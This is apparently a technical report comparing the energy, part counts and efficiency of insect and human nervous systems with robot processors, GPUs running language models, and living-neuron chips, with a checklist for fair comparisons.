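# The energy and component efficiency of animal nervous systems and digital hardware in perception and control

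## Nervous systems and chips as machines for sensing and acting

An animal's nervous system and a robot's electronics both take in signals from the surroundings, such as light, sound or the pull of gravity, and turn them into commands for muscles or motors. Both use energy to do this, and both consist of many small parts: neurons and the synapses between them in the animal, transistors and wires in the machine. Neuroscientists, roboticists and chip designers compare the two for different reasons. Someone building a drone the size of a large insect has only a tiny battery and wants to know how a real insect manages on so little energy. Someone estimating the resources needed to reproduce biological intelligence in a machine wants to know how much energy and material nervous systems use for tasks that machines can already do.

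Perception and control are a natural place to start comparing nervous systems and chips, because they share tasks such as judging motion, recognising an object, following a target and staying upright.

### From eye to muscle, and from camera to motor

When a gust of wind tips a fly to one side, the image of its surroundings slides across its eyes, and the photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, detect the change. A photoreceptor, like every neuron, keeps a voltage across its outer membrane because it holds less sodium and more potassium than the fluid outside. Light opens channels in the membrane, ions (charged atoms) flow through them, and the voltage shifts. This shift changes how much transmitter, a chemical messenger, the cell releases at its synapses, the contacts where one neuron acts on the next. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron, changing that neuron's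 voltage.

Most neurons add up many such inputs. When the sum crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of transmitter at the far end. The effect of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic operation, which this report later uses as a unit of work. After several stages the signal reaches a motor neuron, whose axon ends on a muscle. Transmitter released there raises calcium inside the muscle fibre, which makes the fibre contract and changes the wing stroke.

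Besides its eyes, a fly has halteres, small club-shaped organs behind the wings that work as gyroscopes. *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* (de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues, 2022) describes how flies add this fast mechanical signal to the slower visual one. The paper also describes how the body helps control flight without neurons. After a rapid escape manoeuvre, for example, a fruit fly's body turns passively into the direction of flight.

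In a small drone, each pixel of the image sensor collects electric charge freed by incoming light, a converter turns the charge into a number, and the numbers for a whole frame go into memory. The processor then fetches them, a few at a time, along with the stored numbers that its program needs. If the program is an artificial neural network, most of the work consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the product to a running sum. The result might be an estimate of how fast the drone is drifting. A control loop compares the estimate with the intended motion and computes a thrust for each rotor, and the motor controllers switch current to the motors accordingly.

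Energy use depends heavily on where the connection weights are stored. A synapse stores its own strength, so signals in a brain pass through the memory itself. An ordinary processor keeps the weights in a separate memory and has to move them to the arithmetic circuits.

Robots carry several types of processor:

- A CPU (central processing unit) works through a general-purpose program step by step, on one or a few cores. A microcontroller is a small CPU with its memory on the same chip.
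- A GPU (graphics processing unit) applies the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits neural networks.
- A dedicated accelerator has circuits laid out for one kind of task and does little else.
- A neuromorphic chip consists of units that imitate neurons, and it computes mainly when signals arrive.

### Where the energy goes

Neurons use much of their energy to pump out the sodium that enters with every spike and excitatory input. Without this pumping, the cell would lose its voltage. Protein pumps in the membrane run on ATP, a molecule that cells make using energy from glucose. The pumps release that energy by splitting ATP, and move three sodium ions out of the cell for each molecule they split. Neurons also use ATP to take transmitter back up and repack it into vesicles, the small packets from which a synapse releases it.

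ATP supplies nearly all of this energy, so physiologists often measure it in ATP molecules. The conversion to joules depends somewhat on conditions in the cell, but the usual textbook figure is about 50 kilojoules per mole, or about 8 × 10^-20 J per molecule. A modelling paper, *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators*, uses figures of 0.71 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike, including transmitter release, and 0.342 × 10^9 per second to hold the resting voltage. These are equivalent to about 57 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike and 27 picowatts at rest.

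Figures like these come from adding up calculated ion flows, and they have changed over the years. According to the review *Synapses*, the first such budget, for rat cortex with neurons firing four times a second, attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to currents on the receiving side of synapses, 13% to resting voltages and 6% to transmitter recycling and calcium. The estimate for spikes relied on the squid giant axon, in which sodium and potassium channels are open together for part of the spike, so some of the inflow is wasted. Mammalian axons waste much less. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, sodium entry during a spike exceeds the theoretical minimum by only 25%. A later budget, cited in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, attributed 22% to spikes, 20% to resting voltages and about 50% to the receiving side of synapses.

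Estimates also differ on how much of the total energy goes to signalling. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* attributes nearly 75% of grey matter's energy use to it. But *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* cites experiments in which blocking the sodium pump, and with it signalling, left about 45% of baseline consumption, so signalling accounts for only about 55%. The rest goes to upkeep, such as constantly rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton. The experimental figure seems more trustworthy. These budgets describe mammals, mostly rodents, so their percentages are an unreliable guide to energy use in a fly.

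Chips, like neurons, use energy to charge and discharge their parts. Each wire and the transistors attached to it act as a small capacitor. Switching it from 0 to 1 and back draws an energy of CV² from the supply, where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. This switching energy all becomes heat. Transistors also leak a small current even when they are off, so an idle chip still draws power.

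Moving data also takes switching energy, because it charges long wires with a large capacitance, and this can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 J) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. That ratio is close to a worst case, because designers try to use each fetched number many times. Still, arithmetic often takes only a small share of the energy. *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system* describes a model of part of the fruit fly's sense of smell on a reconfigurable chip. The clock generator, memory blocks and leakage take most of the chip's power, while logic, multipliers and the wiring for signals and clocks take 18.5%.

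Neuromorphic chips have these overheads too. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* separates them from the energy the hardware uses for signals. It measures the system's power when idle, then with simulated neurons that don't fire, then with neurons that do, and subtracts each measurement from the next. The silent neurons roughly correspond to real neurons holding their resting voltage.

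### The power of whole brains

Physiologists estimate a brain's energy use from the oxygen or glucose it consumes. Oxygen works well because each millilitre consumed releases roughly 20 J, almost regardless of the mix of sugar and fat the tissue burns. In a living mammal, they can calculate the brain's oxygen use by multiplying its blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering and leaving it. The 1981 survey *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates* found direct measurements of whole-brain oxygen use in living animals for only five species: rat, cat, dog, rhesus monkey and human.

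The usual round figure for the human brain's power consumption is 20 W, which *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* (2026) also gives. At 20.4 J per millilitre of oxygen, the brain would use about 59 ml a minute. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 4.8 × 10^-6 calories a day for each human neuron, which also comes to 20 W for 86 billion neurons. The agreement is probably not an independent check, since the easiest way to get a per-neuron figure is to divide the whole brain's consumption by the number of neurons.

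The 20 W is the rate at which fuel is burned, so it corresponds to the power a computer draws at the wall socket. Less than that reaches the pumps. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* estimates that about 90% of a mammal's oxygen use occurs in the mitochondria, and that only about 80% of this share is coupled to making ATP. Adding up the energy supplied by ATP should therefore give a smaller number than measuring oxygen use.

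Insect brains are too small for blood samples, so Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, dissected whole brains from workers of eleven ant species. They placed the brains in small wells of nutrient solution at 32 °C and recorded how fast the oxygen in each well declined, over twelve cycles lasting about an hour. They averaged the last three cycles and excluded brains with unstable readings. The largest brain (0.229 mg) used 1.64 µW, while one of half that mass (0.114 mg) used 1.76 µW, so brain size alone is a poor guide to power use.

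A single fruit-fly brain in a similar analyser uses slightly more than 150 picomoles of oxygen a minute. At the same 20.4 J per millilitre of oxygen, that is about 1.1 µW.

We lack a direct measurement of how much power a working honeybee brain uses. Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024), in *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes in honeybees*, measured the oxygen use of bee brains, but they analysed the maximum rate, reached by making the cells permeable and supplying fuel freely. A working brain may use much less. BioNumbers' *Volume of brain*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, puts the honeybee's brain at about one cubic millimetre, or roughly a milligram. The two ant brains used about 7 and 15 µW per milligram, so scaling by tissue mass gives a rough estimate of 7 to 15 µW for the bee. The lower end looks likelier, because Perl and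 colleagues found that the larger ant species used less energy per milligram of brain, and Tait and colleagues found the same for larger brains among bees.

Scaling by neuron count gives a different estimate. *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement* puts the average neuron's power use at about 2.5 × 10^-10 W in warm-blooded animals and 0.56 × 10^-10 W in cold-blooded ones. A bee has about a million neurons, so its brain would use 56 µW at the cold-blooded value. Insect neurons are mostly smaller than vertebrate ones, which is a reason to prefer the estimate by mass, but the bee brain's power use is still uncertain by a factor of several.

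Some published figures are much higher. De Croon and colleagues write that insect brains use "a few milliwatts", and *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* gives a range between microwatts and milliwatts for bees and flies. An ant's brain cannot use milliwatts. Perl and colleagues attribute 6% of the resting metabolism of their largest species to its brain, so the whole resting animal runs on about 27 µW. The dissected brains received no signals from eyes or antennae, and they lacked the nerve cord in the thorax that holds the motor neurons for legs and wings. A flying insect's nervous system surely uses more than they did, but a thousandfold more is very hard to believe.

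### Onboard computers, and what to compare

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) lists typical power figures for processors that robots carry, and three of these processors span the range of power. The STM32F4 is a microcontroller that controls the Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone. The GAP9 is a low-power chip with nine small cores that work in parallel to run small neural networks. The Jetson TX2 is a GPU module for larger robots. Nvidia released the TX2 in 2017 and has since released faster modules, so here it represents a class of device more than the state of the art.

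| System | Power | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | about 20 W | oxygen use in living people |
| Honeybee brain | 7–15 µW | scaled by mass from ants |
| Ant brain, two species | 1.64 and 1.76 µW | oxygen use of excised brains |
| Fruit-fly brain | about 1.1 µW | oxygen use of excised brains |
| Jetson TX2 | 7.5 W | typical rating |
| STM32F4 | 100 mW | typical rating |
| GAP9 | 50 mW | typical rating |

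The microcontroller draws about 90,000 times the power of the fly's brain, and the GPU module draws less than half the power of a human brain. Neither ratio is a good measure of efficiency, because the jobs are so different. On the Crazyflie, the STM32F4 estimates the drone's position and speed and keeps it level, but Zango and Lan judge it too slow for mapping or for detecting objects in full images. The fly's brain handles sight, smell, navigation and courtship. Power is also a rate, so a device that draws ten times the power but finishes in a hundredth of the time uses a tenth of the energy.

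Energy is therefore the first of three quantities this report compares, where possible in joules per completed task. The second is the number of parts, though it is not obvious what to count, since a synapse both stores a value and applies it, while a transistor only switches. The third is size, meaning mass and volume. In a flying machine, added mass also increases energy use. Zango and Lan give the example of a 4.4 g add-on board that runs neural networks on the Crazyflie drone. It raises the power use of the electronics by only about 1.5%, but the drone has to lift it, and flight time falls from about 440 seconds to 340.

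## What a fair comparison has to count

To compare an animal with a machine, we need the energy behind each finished piece of work, such as one image classified or one word spoken:

energy per result = total power × time ÷ number of results

A chip that draws 5 W and classifies 1,000 images in ten seconds uses 50 millijoules (mJ) per image. Comparing this figure with a nervous system's is fair only if both produce results of the same quality equally fast.

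*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives an extreme case of unequal quality. Verma ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school maths problems and capped the length of its answers in tokens, the words and word fragments that such models produce one at a time. The model got 0.08% of the problems right with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The eight-token answers must have used far less energy each, but hardly any were useful.

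Dividing the energy used by the number of correct answers takes errors into account. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports this measure for 86 freely downloadable language models. Among the set-ups that solved at least 80% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. This measure can still mislead in control tasks, since a drone that computes 99 accurate corrections and one badly wrong one may crash. Delay also matters, because a correction can arrive too late to stop the drone from tipping over.

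### Idle power

Two hypothetical boards classify images equally well, at up to 50 images a second. Board A draws 2 W when idle and 3 W when working. Board B draws 0.1 W when idle and 2.1 W when working.

| Energy per image | Board A | Board B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 images a second, total power | 60 mJ | 42 mJ |
| 50 images a second, delta power only | 20 mJ | 40 mJ |
| 1 image a second, total power | 2,020 mJ | 140 mJ |

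Board A looks twice as efficient as board B by delta power, which is running power minus idle power, but board B is more efficient by total power. If images arrive only once a second, both boards spend most of their time waiting, and board A uses 14 times as much energy as board B. Delta power helps an engineer find which part of a device uses the energy, but the battery has to supply the idle power as well. In measurements on a real drone, the ratio between its processors also depends on how idle power is treated.

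Brains have no idle state in this sense. According to *Neuroscience of Behavior*, the human brain takes about 20% of the body's resting energy and continues to use energy under anaesthesia. Researchers dispute how much its consumption rises when someone starts a task. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* answers critics who hold that it hardly changes from rest, and cites measurable drops in glucose in the visual cortex when people look at strong stimuli. Both sides could be right, since a large change in one region can be small relative to the whole brain's 20 W. Either way, delta power, which counts only the increase over rest, would leave out most of the energy that keeps a brain able to respond, so total power is the better choice for both brains and hardware.

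### Where the system ends

Every power figure covers a particular set of parts, and the limit of that set is the system boundary. Moving this boundary can erase a difference between two machines. Yang and Armour ran the same models on a small desktop computer, Nvidia's GB10, and on a workstation graphics card, the RTX PRO 6000. When only the GB10's GPU was measured, it used 0.61 times as much energy as the card. But the card's figure included its memory, and the GB10's did not. With the GB10's whole package counted, including memory, the ratio was 1.03. This comparison slightly disadvantages the GB10, because it includes the GB10's CPU but not the CPU of the card's host computer. Without the GB10's CPU cores, the ratio would be about 0.93.

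None of these readings includes cooling. Google's services use about 1.7 times as much energy in total as their active accelerator chips alone, according to the company's own figures, which Yang and Armour cite. That total includes host computers, idle capacity and building infrastructure.

The 20 W figure for the human brain excludes the energy used by the heart that supplies it with blood and the gut that supplies it with fuel. The whole body uses about 100 W. The figures for excised ant brains exclude the eyes and antennae, and a figure for a robot's processor may exclude the camera. For anything that flies, the comparison should also include the energy needed to carry each part, such as the Crazyflie's add-on board.

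Some comparisons go back further, to the source of the energy. Crops typically store around one percent of the sunlight that falls on them, while a solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity, so counting sunlight makes a brain look far less efficient. But this mostly compares farms with solar panels. A comparison of brains and chips can sensibly start with the fuel that the tissue burns and the electricity that enters the device.

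### Many users, one memory

Language models in data centres owe much of their speed to batching, which means processing requests from many users together. To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory. In a batch of 100 requests, each weight that the GPU fetches serves all 100, which spreads the energy of fetching it. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, models the energy per token as

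E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the weights once, and m is the energy that each request adds.

We can estimate k and m from measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, ran on one Nvidia B200 GPU and used 0.209 J a token in batches of 128 and 0.151 J in batches of 512. The formula fits both values if k is about 9.9 J and m about 0.13 J. Serving a single user would then take about 10 J a token, some 66 times as much as in batches of 512. This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, because a batch of one is far outside the measured range.

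Yang and Armour measured the single-user case directly, in seven set-ups on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Each token took 9.8 to 33 J, on average 6.6 times as much as with full batches. Tokens per second fell by a factor of 11, while power fell only by a factor of 1.5. The increase in energy per token is smaller than the formula gives for Qwen, probably in part because these models were writing long maths and coding answers, which take up GPU memory and so limit the size of the full batches.

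Chung and colleagues found that larger batches also mean longer delays. A drone's processor, like a brain, serves a single user. It has to react to the drone's own camera within milliseconds and can't wait to batch those images with images from other drones. It therefore handles one image at a time, and energy figures from a data centre's large batches don't apply to it.

### Precision, and measured against calculated energy

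A network can use less energy if it stores its numbers with fewer bits. Yang and Armour found that, with full batches, using 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones saved about a quarter of the energy, with no measurable change in the overall scores. But in batches of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used 13 to 56% more energy in all seven comparisons. Converting between number formats takes energy, and small batches leave much of the GPU's 8-bit arithmetic capacity unused. The software that runs the model also affects energy use. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), two optimised programs used 25–40% less energy per token than a standard one. A figure in operations per watt is therefore of little use for judging a working system unless the number format, batch size and software are also reported.

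Some published energy figures are calculated rather than measured. In *Active Spiking Perception*, Jain, Pawa and colleagues (2026) estimate the energy of a spiking network that recognises three-dimensional shapes by counting its operations and multiplying by 4.6 picojoules for each multiply-accumulate and 0.9 picojoules for each standalone addition, values for an old generation of chips. They call this "an analytical model and not silicon". This kind of estimate leaves out idle power and the energy for fetching weights, which can be larger than everything it includes.

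### Upbringing and training

Trained networks and grown animals both used energy to acquire their abilities. Olin-Ammentorp estimates this energy for a human by multiplying the whole body's 100 W by the time spent learning, since the whole body may take part in gathering experience. Over 25 years, the total is about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with the energy used to train a language model with 10 billion weights.

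The energy used in growing up or training adds less to each result the more often the system uses what it has learned. Someone who goes on to speak 10,000 words a day for fifty years utters about 180 million words, so those 25 years add more than 400 J to each word. A model that took the same energy to train and then wrote a trillion words would add 0.08 J to each. The model can write that many because its owner can run thousands of copies, whereas every person has to grow up separately. But the person also learned to walk, cook and recognise faces in those years, so it makes little sense to attribute all of that energy to speech.

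People also disagree about what in animals corresponds to training a network. Some choose evolution, because it shaped the brain before birth, and this makes the animal's energy total enormous. Others choose learning within a lifetime. An untrained network already has a design and a learning rule, much as a newborn does, so the counterpart of evolution would be the engineers' years of trial and error. For humans, lifetime learning seems the better match, because a genome is far too small to list the strengths of individual synapses. It fits insects less well, since they hatch with much of their behaviour in place. Nobody can measure the energy that evolution used, so it's safest to compare the energy of running each system and report the energy of learning separately.

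### Animals do many things at once

A brain's power consumption covers everything the brain does. A honeybee telling one flower from another is also flying, keeping its balance and remembering the way home, whereas a chip that classifies images may do nothing else. Attributing all of the bee brain's power to recognition therefore overstates how much power recognition needs.

One answer is to set limits on the energy a task uses. The whole brain's energy use is an upper limit for any one task. Counting only the neurons that respond to the task gives a much lower figure, though probably too low, because those neurons depend on others for input and for control of attention. If the animal's whole brain uses less energy than the machine, counting only the part used for the task would increase the animal's advantage. If the machine uses less energy than the whole brain but more than the responding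 neurons, the question stays open.

Versatility can count in the machine's favour too. Unlike a bee's brain, a GPU can load a new program, so one that classifies images today can run a speech recogniser tomorrow. Some of its circuits and energy go into that flexibility.

### Six joules a word

Olin-Ammentorp applies energy per result to language. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, and mostly between 100 and 300. A brain running on 20 W uses 1,200 J in a minute, so a word takes 6 J, or between 4 and 12 J over the range of speeds. Olin-Ammentorp took data on twelve language models from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) and counted two tokens per word. Running in batches on H100 and B200 GPUs, the models used less energy per word than people do. Olin-Ammentorp's significance test for the difference adds little, because the human values come from an assumed spread of speaking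 rates rather than from measured speakers.

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain's energy use towards each word, even though the speaker is also seeing, breathing and staying upright, because these processes aren't optional. This is a good argument if we want to know how much energy it takes to have a person say something, but it's weaker if we want to know how efficiently neurons handle language. If talking raised the brain's power by 1 W and we counted only that increase, a word would take 0.3 J, about the same as Qwen 3 32B in large batches. But we would then have to subtract the GPU's idle power too.

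The table shows how far the answer moves with the boundary and the batch size.

| Case | Energy per word | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person talking | 6 J | whole brain |
| Person talking | 30 J | whole body |
| Qwen 3 32B, batches of 512 | 0.3 J | GPU only |
| Qwen 3 32B, batches of 512 | 0.5 J | data centre, using Google's factor of 1.7 |
| Seven larger set-ups, one user at a time | 20–66 J | eight GPUs only |

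In large batches, the language model uses less than a tenth of the speaker's energy, even including the data centre's overheads. When it serves one user at a time on a big server, it uses between three and eleven times as much as the speaker. By the batching formula, Qwen 3 32B would match the speaker's energy use at about four simultaneous users. Olin-Ammentorp also notes that the models, unlike brains, depend on batching for their efficiency.

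People and language models also do different jobs. Conversation is about the fastest way for a person to produce words, and the brain of someone who writes 20 finished words a minute uses 60 J per word. Language models can generate a lot of working before they answer. On problem-solving tasks, Chung and colleagues measured an average of 7,035 tokens and 2,192 J per response for Qwen 3 32B, against 627 tokens and 95 J in ordinary conversation. A human brain uses 2,192 J in just under two minutes. Whether the person or the model is more efficient depends on who gets the problem right, and the words-per-joule comparison doesn't account for accuracy.

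### Neurons on a chip

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, makes the CL1, a computer in which human neurons grown from stem cells live on a chip. Electrodes on the chip stimulate the neurons and record their spikes. In Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, the company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, says the CL1 draws 30 W, far less than the GPUs in AI data centres. He compares only the power the machines draw, not the results they produce with it.

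In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) report 96,186 power readings taken from 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 W, and 98% of the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 W. These readings are for the hardware that exchanges signals with the cells and supports them, including the pumps, gas mixing, heating and filtration needed to keep the neurons alive.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the cells' own power use, but we can estimate it from the human brain's average of about 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, which includes the supporting cells' share. The team placed up to 200,000 neurons on a chip, so a culture of that size would use about 47 µW, or roughly one part in 500,000 of the unit's power. Neurons in a dish may be more or less active than neurons in a brain, but even with a tenfold error, the cells' share would be negligible and the support hardware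 would account for nearly all the power. The same hardware might be able to keep a larger culture alive, which would lower the energy per neuron, much as batching lowers the energy per user.

The neurons had to steer a simulated creature to food on a six-by-six grid. A signal indicated whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and the chip region with the strongest response determined the next move. At the twelve best settings, each move took two to four seconds of stimulation, and the feedback afterwards lasted twice as long. At the median power, this comes to roughly 140 to 270 J a move.

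The cultures learned, and at their best settings they outscored a small artificial network that was also tuned and had the same amount of practice, by 18% in one experiment and 25% in another. The artificial network needed at least four times as many rounds of practice to catch up. But it had a hidden layer of only eight units, so choosing a move takes a few dozen multiply-accumulates, which a microcontroller can do with far less than a millijoule. On this task, the living neurons needed less practice, but the system around them used far more energy per move.

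Zhou and colleagues reject a comparison in FLOP/s per watt because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic and nobody knows exactly how they compute. Measuring energy per result avoids this problem, since it only requires counting the moves.

In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners presented a rack of 20 units in Singapore. According to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons*, the company says a full rack draws 800 to 1,000 W, but the announcement included no benchmark and no figure for work done per watt. The article first gave roughly the rack's power as that of a single unit, which was more than thirty times too high, and The Next Web later corrected the unit's figure to about 25 W.

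### Attempts at common rules

Several benchmarks fix some of these choices in advance. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) sets up two tracks for neuromorphic computing. The algorithm track scores a network independently of any particular chip, by its accuracy, memory use, share of connections and signals that are zero, and number of synaptic operations. The system track measures the speed and energy use of complete devices. The algorithm track lets researchers compare networks before suitable hardware exists, but it leaves out idle power and the energy for moving data, so a network with fewer operations won't necessarily use less energy. NeuroBench compares machines with one another and has no rules for attributing an animal's energy use to a task.

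Benchmarks for language models differ mainly in how many requests they batch together and which hardware they meter. The AI Energy Score, run by the company Hugging Face, tests every model with one request at a time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* criticises this for not resembling real services, but accepts that the score serves a different purpose. One request at a time is the better match for comparisons with a single brain or a robot. Chung and colleagues use large batches but meter only the GPUs, which by their account take 50–70% of a data centre's power. *TokenPowerBench* gives energy per token both for the GPUs and in total.

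These efforts at least measure energy directly. The usual substitutes, such as model size and token count, are poor guides to energy use. In *TokenPowerBench*, a Llama 3 model with 70 times as many weights as another used only 7.3 times the energy per token. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generate puts 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use.

### A checklist

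For any claim that an animal is more efficient than a machine, or the reverse, it helps to check:

- What counts as one result, and did both sides reach the same accuracy within the same delay?
- Which parts does each power figure cover, including sensors, memory, cooling and support equipment?
- Does the figure include idle power?
- How many requests did the machine process together, and at what precision?
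- Did someone measure the energy, or calculate it from a count of operations?
- What else was the animal's nervous system doing, and how much of its energy does the comparison charge to the task?
- If the energy for learning is in the count, over how many results does it spread?

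## The energy of a single operation

Chip designers often compare brains and chips by the energy of one operation, because they can do so without agreeing on a task. They divide the power of each by the number of operations it performs per second. The best-known comparison is between a microprocessor and the human brain, in Carver Mead's 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. The microprocessor performed about 10 million operations per second on 1 W, or 10^-7 J per operation. Mead estimated that the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receiving ten pulses per second, and runs on a few watts. It therefore uses roughly 10^-16 J per synaptic operation, a billionth of the chip's energy per operation.

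Mead expected chips to improve by another factor of 100 before transistors became too small to work. He estimated that the brain would still be ten million times more efficient, and that a digital machine working at the brain's rate would need 10 MW. His figures for the brain and for digital hardware both now look wrong, and both errors overstated the gap.

### Brains and accelerators today

Olin-Ammentorp repeats the calculation for the brain with newer figures: 20 W, an average of 0.7 spikes a second, and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. This gives

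energy per synaptic operation = 20 W ÷ (10^14 to 10^15 × 0.7 per second) ≈ 0.03 to 0.3 pJ

This is equivalent to 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The energy per operation is 300 to 3,000 times Mead's figure, mostly because Mead assumed 14 times as many spikes and much lower power.

Chips improved far more than a hundredfold. Olin-Ammentorp compares the brain with 170 AI accelerators from a survey by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit integers come close to that figure or exceed it. If the trend continues, within about a decade a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation.

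The ratings make these chips look more efficient than they are. Makers usually count a MAC as two operations, so a chip rated at 3.5 trillion operations per joule performs only 1.75 trillion MACs per joule. Most of the ratings in the survey are also peak figures, which apply only when every arithmetic circuit is constantly in use.

The sustained efficiency of Nvidia's B200, a common data-centre GPU in 2025, can fall far below its peak. Nvidia rates it at about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or 9 quadrillion 4-bit ones, at 1,000 W. For sustained use, Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 J a token for the language model Qwen 3 32B in batches of 512. Producing a token uses each of the 32 billion weights about once, so each MAC took about 4.7 pJ. For a single user, the batching formula's estimate of 10 J a token gives about 310 pJ per MAC.

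| Device | Energy per MAC or instruction | Multiple of a synaptic operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microprocessor, 1990 | 100,000 pJ | 350,000–3.5 million |
| B200, 16-bit peak | 0.9 pJ | 3–30 |
| B200, 4-bit peak | 0.2 pJ | 0.8–8 |
| B200, measured, batches of 512 | 4.7 pJ | 16–160 |
| B200, estimated, one user | 310 pJ | 1,100–11,000 |

At its 4-bit peak, the GPU is about as efficient as the lower estimate for the brain. But when the GPU serves only one user, which is a fairer comparison, the brain is at least a thousand times as efficient.

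Kwabena Boahen's laboratory at Stanford, which designs neuromorphic chips, nevertheless maintains on its web page *Our Technology* that Mead's ten-million-fold prediction proved correct. This is true of ordinary processors if they are compared with Mead's own figure for the brain. The STM32F4 on the Crazyflie drone draws 100 mW at 168 million clock cycles a second, so each cycle uses about 0.6 nJ, six million times Mead's 10^-16 J. But with the newer brain figure the ratio falls to between 2,000 and 20,000, and an instruction on a general-purpose processor is not much like a synaptic operation.

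### How good is the brain figure?

The tenfold range in the estimate reflects only the uncertainty about the number of synapses, but the estimate depends just as much on the firing rate. At four spikes a second, which physiologists have often assumed for rat cortex, a synaptic operation would take only 0.005 to 0.05 pJ. Multiplying an average rate by the total number of synapses also assumes that neurons with many synapses fire about as often as those with few, which nobody has established for the whole brain.

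Measurements of cortex give a partial check. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the glucose that a volume of cortex consumes by the number of synapses in it. A synapse in primate cortex uses between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP molecules a second, or about 13 to 22 femtowatts. At 0.7 spikes a second, this is 0.02 to 0.03 pJ per operation, close to the lower end of Olin-Ammentorp's range. We should expect this estimate to be slightly lower because it measures the energy in ATP, while the 20 W figure measures the energy in fuel.

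Both calculations give an average that includes the energy for keeping the brain alive and ready, so an additional operation may take much less. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of brain-imaging studies in which Sharna Jamadar's group found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest. The figure of 0.03 to 0.3 pJ is therefore mostly a share of the brain's baseline energy use and does not measure the energy that one more synaptic event would take.

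### A synapse is not a multiplier

The comparison treats a synaptic operation as equivalent to a MAC, which Olin-Ammentorp himself calls "undoubtedly reductive". A synapse does more than a MAC in some respects. Its strength changes with use, over periods from milliseconds to years, so the same part computes, stores and learns. Its effect also depends on when the spike arrives. The dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, combine neighbouring inputs in ways that a plain sum can't reproduce. A chip would need several operations, perhaps many, to imitate all this.

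In other respects a synapse does less than a MAC. A spike is either present or absent, so a chip could get the same effect by adding the stored weight, without multiplying. On the older chips whose figures Jain and colleagues used, an addition alone took about a fifth of the energy of a MAC. A synapse's stored weight is also coarse, since differences in synapse size can encode about 4.7 bits. Transmitter release is probabilistic too. If only one in four arriving spikes released transmitter, each effect that reached the next neuron would take four times the energy in the table.

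It is not known whether all of a synapse's complexity is useful for a given task. Some of it may be needed only to get a reliable result from unreliable parts. A tenfold or thirtyfold difference in energy per operation is therefore weak evidence about which system is more efficient at a task. A difference of several thousandfold is harder to attribute to how an operation is defined.

### What neurons use their energy for

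Physiologists base their energy budgets for neurons on calculated ion flows. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) explain the method in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, and it can be illustrated with a millimetre of axon.

Suppose the axon is 0.3 micrometres across. A millimetre of it has about 940 square micrometres of membrane. At the usual 1 microfarad per square centimetre, its capacitance is 9.4 picofarads. A spike changes the voltage by about 0.1 V, which requires at least 5.9 million sodium ions to enter. In cortical neurons the actual number is about 1.24 times this minimum, because some potassium flows out while the sodium is flowing in. The pump that removes the sodium uses one ATP molecule for every three ions, so it needs 2.4 million ATP molecules, or about 0.2 pJ.

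David Attwell and Simon Laughlin built the first budget of this kind in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They used the squid axon's factor of 4 instead of 1.24, which made their figure for spikes too high. Their total for a rat neuron firing four times a second was 3.29 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second (BioNumbers, *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*), or about 0.26 nanowatts.

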